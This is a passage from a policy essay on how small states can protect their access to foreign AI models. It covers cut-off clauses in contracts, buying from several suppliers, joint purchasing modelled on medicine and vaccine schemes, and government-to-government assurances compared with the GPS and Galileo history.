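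A buyer can still settle in advance who pays for an interruption. OpenAI's exemption for events outside either side's control doesn't cover payments, so a ministry that has committed to a minimum purchase might owe money for a service it can't use. It could ask for a contract that refunds prepaid fees and lets it leave without penalty if the service stops for more than a few days. These terms seem obtainable, since OpenAI already refunds prepaid fees if it has to end a contract because of an intellectual property claim.

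### Buying from several suppliers

The right to leave a supplier is of little use without another to switch to. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer states, plus an open-weight fallback. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president similarly told national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

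In *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*, Ito (2026) adds that being able to switch discourages coercion, because a threat to withdraw one model is then much weaker. Ito co-founded the Japanese company Sakana AI, so he has a commercial interest in buyers looking beyond the largest American providers. His argument is still sound for a country that somebody wants to coerce, but not for a bystander, as Singapore was in June.

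How much a second supplier helps depends on why the first one fails. Suppose each provider has a 5% chance each year of withdrawing its models for months, either for its own reasons or because of an order aimed at it alone. Suppose also that each producer state has a 2% chance each year of barring all its providers from selling abroad, and that these events are independent. Both figures are guesses.

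| Suppliers | Chance of losing all of them in a year |
|---|---|
| One American | 6.9% |
| Two American | 2.2% |
| Three American | 2.0% |
| One American and one Chinese | 0.5% |

A second American supplier removes most of the risk that comes from individual companies but does not protect against a general ban. A second supplier would have been enough in June, when the order covered only Anthropic. A third American supplier adds almost no further protection. The last figure is probably too low, because a crisis between the United States and China could lead both to restrict exports at the same time.

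Keeping the second supplier ready costs money every year. The office must repeat its tests when either model changes, keep its staff familiar with both, and send the second supplier some real work so that faults show up early. In the earlier example, one round of testing and approval cost $50,000. If the tax office spent that much each year, it would avoid nearly all of the $1 million loss whenever it could switch. On the odds above, a second American supplier would save it about $47,000 a year on average, slightly less than the $50,000 cost, and a Chinese one about $64,000. An office that would lose only $100,000 from the same break should probably accept the risk.

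But few governments would send tax returns to a Chinese provider, so an office like this one would probably run an open-weight model on its own server.

Buying from suppliers in a second country also brings in that country's laws. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) describes how Malaysia, a much larger economy, hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres so that neither superpower can threaten it with a complete cut-off, but data in those centres may fall within reach of both American and Chinese law. The EU has proposed sorting public computing into four levels, with stricter requirements for European ownership and location as the work becomes more sensitive. A small state could apply the same principle by keeping medical and tax records on its own machines and buying computing for everything else from whoever offers the best terms.

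Chatham House, a London think tank, considers this kind of hedging suitable for countries such as Singapore and Japan, which have the expertise to manage several systems and face no immediate threat to their existence. It warns that connecting several suppliers' products is demanding, and that combining technology from the United States, China and Europe may make all three suspicious. A ministry with two engineers would do better to keep one main supplier and one tested replacement for its few critical services.

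### Buying together

Small states can share some of these costs, as several already do for medicines. Since 1986 nine governments in the Eastern Caribbean, with roughly 600,000 people between them, have bought drugs through a joint procurement service. The service's own survey of 20 common drugs in 2001–02 found prices 44% lower than those its members paid individually. Suppliers compete for one reliable order because members commit to buying contracted drugs only through the service and the regional central bank pays suppliers from accounts that the members fund.

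The Pan American Health Organization has bought vaccines for countries in the Americas since 1979, through a fund that more than 40 countries and territories now use. They all pay the same price, so Dominica pays no more per dose than a country with hundreds of times its population. The fund also required suppliers to give it their lowest price in the world. This discouraged suppliers from charging the poorest countries elsewhere even less, and the organisation eventually made exceptions for some newer vaccines. A group of AI buyers that demanded the lowest price anywhere could cause the same problem.

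Countries that bought AI jointly would get more attention from providers than a single island could. If all fifteen CARICOM members spent 0.4% of GDP on foreign AI, as the invented island does, they would spend about $520 million a year. For a provider with $40 billion in sales, that is 1.3% of sales, compared with 0.1% for the island alone. But governments would control only part of this spending, because firms and households buy most subscriptions themselves.

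Joint buying seems unlikely to save as much on frontier models as it does on medicines. Many common drugs are off patent, so several manufacturers can make the same pill and bid for the order, while frontier models have few sellers and aren't identical. Joint buyers would probably gain more from better terms and shared work than from lower prices. Fifteen governments could share the cost of one set of lawyers and one template contract. Jamaica, Guyana, and Trinidad and Tobago could share the work of testing models on Caribbean English and Creoles, although each Creole would need its own test questions.

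A provider could break up such a group by offering one member a better deal. OpenAI gave people in Malta a free year under terms that neither side has published, and a finance minister in a small Caribbean state might find a similar offer hard to refuse. The medicine buyers avoid this problem because members commit before the bidding starts. AI buyers would need the same commitment, with an exception for products the group doesn't offer.

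Pooling purchases also does little to protect buyers when the producer's government restricts exports. During the pandemic, many small countries relied on COVAX, an international scheme that pooled vaccine purchases. COVAX had a large contract with its main early supplier, an Indian manufacturer. But in March 2021 India restricted exports to deal with its own outbreak, and the manufacturer's deliveries to COVAX didn't resume until November.

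The *AI Playbook for Small States* recommends cooperation more broadly. Singapore and Rwanda developed it for the Forum of Small States and presented it at the United Nations in September 2024. Yew and colleagues describe its main idea as sovereignty through coalitions that pool demand and talent. The Playbook is a guide rather than a purchasing scheme, so the medicine schemes are much better evidence that joint purchasing can work. Those schemes also suggest that regional groups have better prospects than the whole Forum. Its 108 members include Singapore and Papua New Guinea, which would want very different products.

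### Agreements between governments

Only a producer state can promise to limit its own power to stop a service. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that other countries ask producer states for published criteria for restrictions, prior consultation, exemptions for allies and a remedy if things go wrong. They compare these commitments to the security-of-supply assurances that governments seek for energy and defence.

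Leicht proposes framework agreements in which a government negotiates with providers for its own departments and sets guarantees that domestic firms can use in their contracts. That would help firms that could not negotiate alone, such as a family-owned hotel. Leicht also warns against using one remedy for every problem. Being able to switch models protects a country from price gouging, while buying from data centres in several places helps if one supplier rations computing power. No affordable agreement removes the risk of a complete cut-off.

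A country may have to make concessions for access to American technology, as the United Arab Emirates did. Under a partnership announced in May 2025, it agreed to align its security rules with Washington's and to stop American technology from reaching other countries without permission. It also agreed to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as the ones it builds with American technology at home. In return, it got American backing for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Its main AI company, G42, still had to wait until November for a licence to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Despite the partnership, the Emirates was also affected when Anthropic disabled its two newest models worldwide in June 2026.

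Most smaller economies couldn't pay that price, but the United States also offers more standard access. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote packages of American chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. Foreign buyers could get help from federal loans, loan guarantees and technical assistance. The packages must still comply with American export controls, so Washington is offering to help pay for the technology without promising to keep it available. Woodward and Rogoyski think buyers should insist on enforceable continuity guarantees and the right to buy a substitute.

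Chatham House sets out the case for committing fully to one superpower. A country that does so can get the best technology quickly, perhaps at a lower price, and doesn't have to manage several competing systems. This may be the most sensible choice for a state with a serious security threat or little technical capacity. Many small island states have little technical capacity, but Chatham House is writing for middle powers, and its main example is the Emirates, which had money and energy to bargain with.

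A country that commits to one partner has few options if that partner's priorities change. It may have to accept standards it dislikes, and it can lose access to the rival's technology and markets. Chatham House concludes that "Alignment is not a hedge", because the country relies on a single supplier state. It advises governments that choose this course to put in writing what access the partner guarantees and when the partner may suspend it, and to keep enough expertise at home to leave.

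Written agreements between friendly governments also have limits. Britain, a much closer American ally than most small states, signed a technology deal with Washington that Leicht considered a good model, but the deal stalled. Singapore has had a free trade agreement with the United States since 2004, with exceptions for essential security, but in April 2025 Washington imposed a 10% tariff on its goods.

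### The Galileo precedent

Satellite navigation offers a longer test of whether countries believe such assurances. In 1994 the United States told the UN's civil aviation agency that it intended to provide civilian GPS free of charge for the foreseeable future, with at least six years' notice before ending the service. But it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000, and it kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. In 2002 European governments, most of them US military allies, approved the development of their own system, Galileo, despite the Pentagon's opposition.

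Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that such assurances are never fully credible, even between friends. They think the problem is worse for AI because private companies, which also answer to shareholders and creditors, control the models. Their reading of Galileo is fair but somewhat too simple. European governments also wanted contracts for their aerospace companies, better accuracy and civilian control, so Europe might have built Galileo even if it had trusted Washington completely. The United States has never cut Europe off from GPS, so the promise has held.

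Galileo shows that a rich group of allies thought a promise of this kind wasn't enough for something its transport and armed forces relied on. Galileo offered its first services only in 2016, so European users depended on the American promise for 14 years after the decision to build an alternative. Smaller economies will depend on such promises for frontier AI for much longer, so even an imperfect promise is worth having.

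Six months' notice, rather than six years, would be enough, since it would give the hypothetical tax office three times as long as it needs to change models. But the June 2026 order was meant to stop an ability that officials considered dangerous, and a government in that situation will want to act the same day. A realistic agreement would therefore let Washington block specific uses, such as writing cyberattacks, at once, but require notice before it cut off a foreign benefits office that uses a model to sort its mail.
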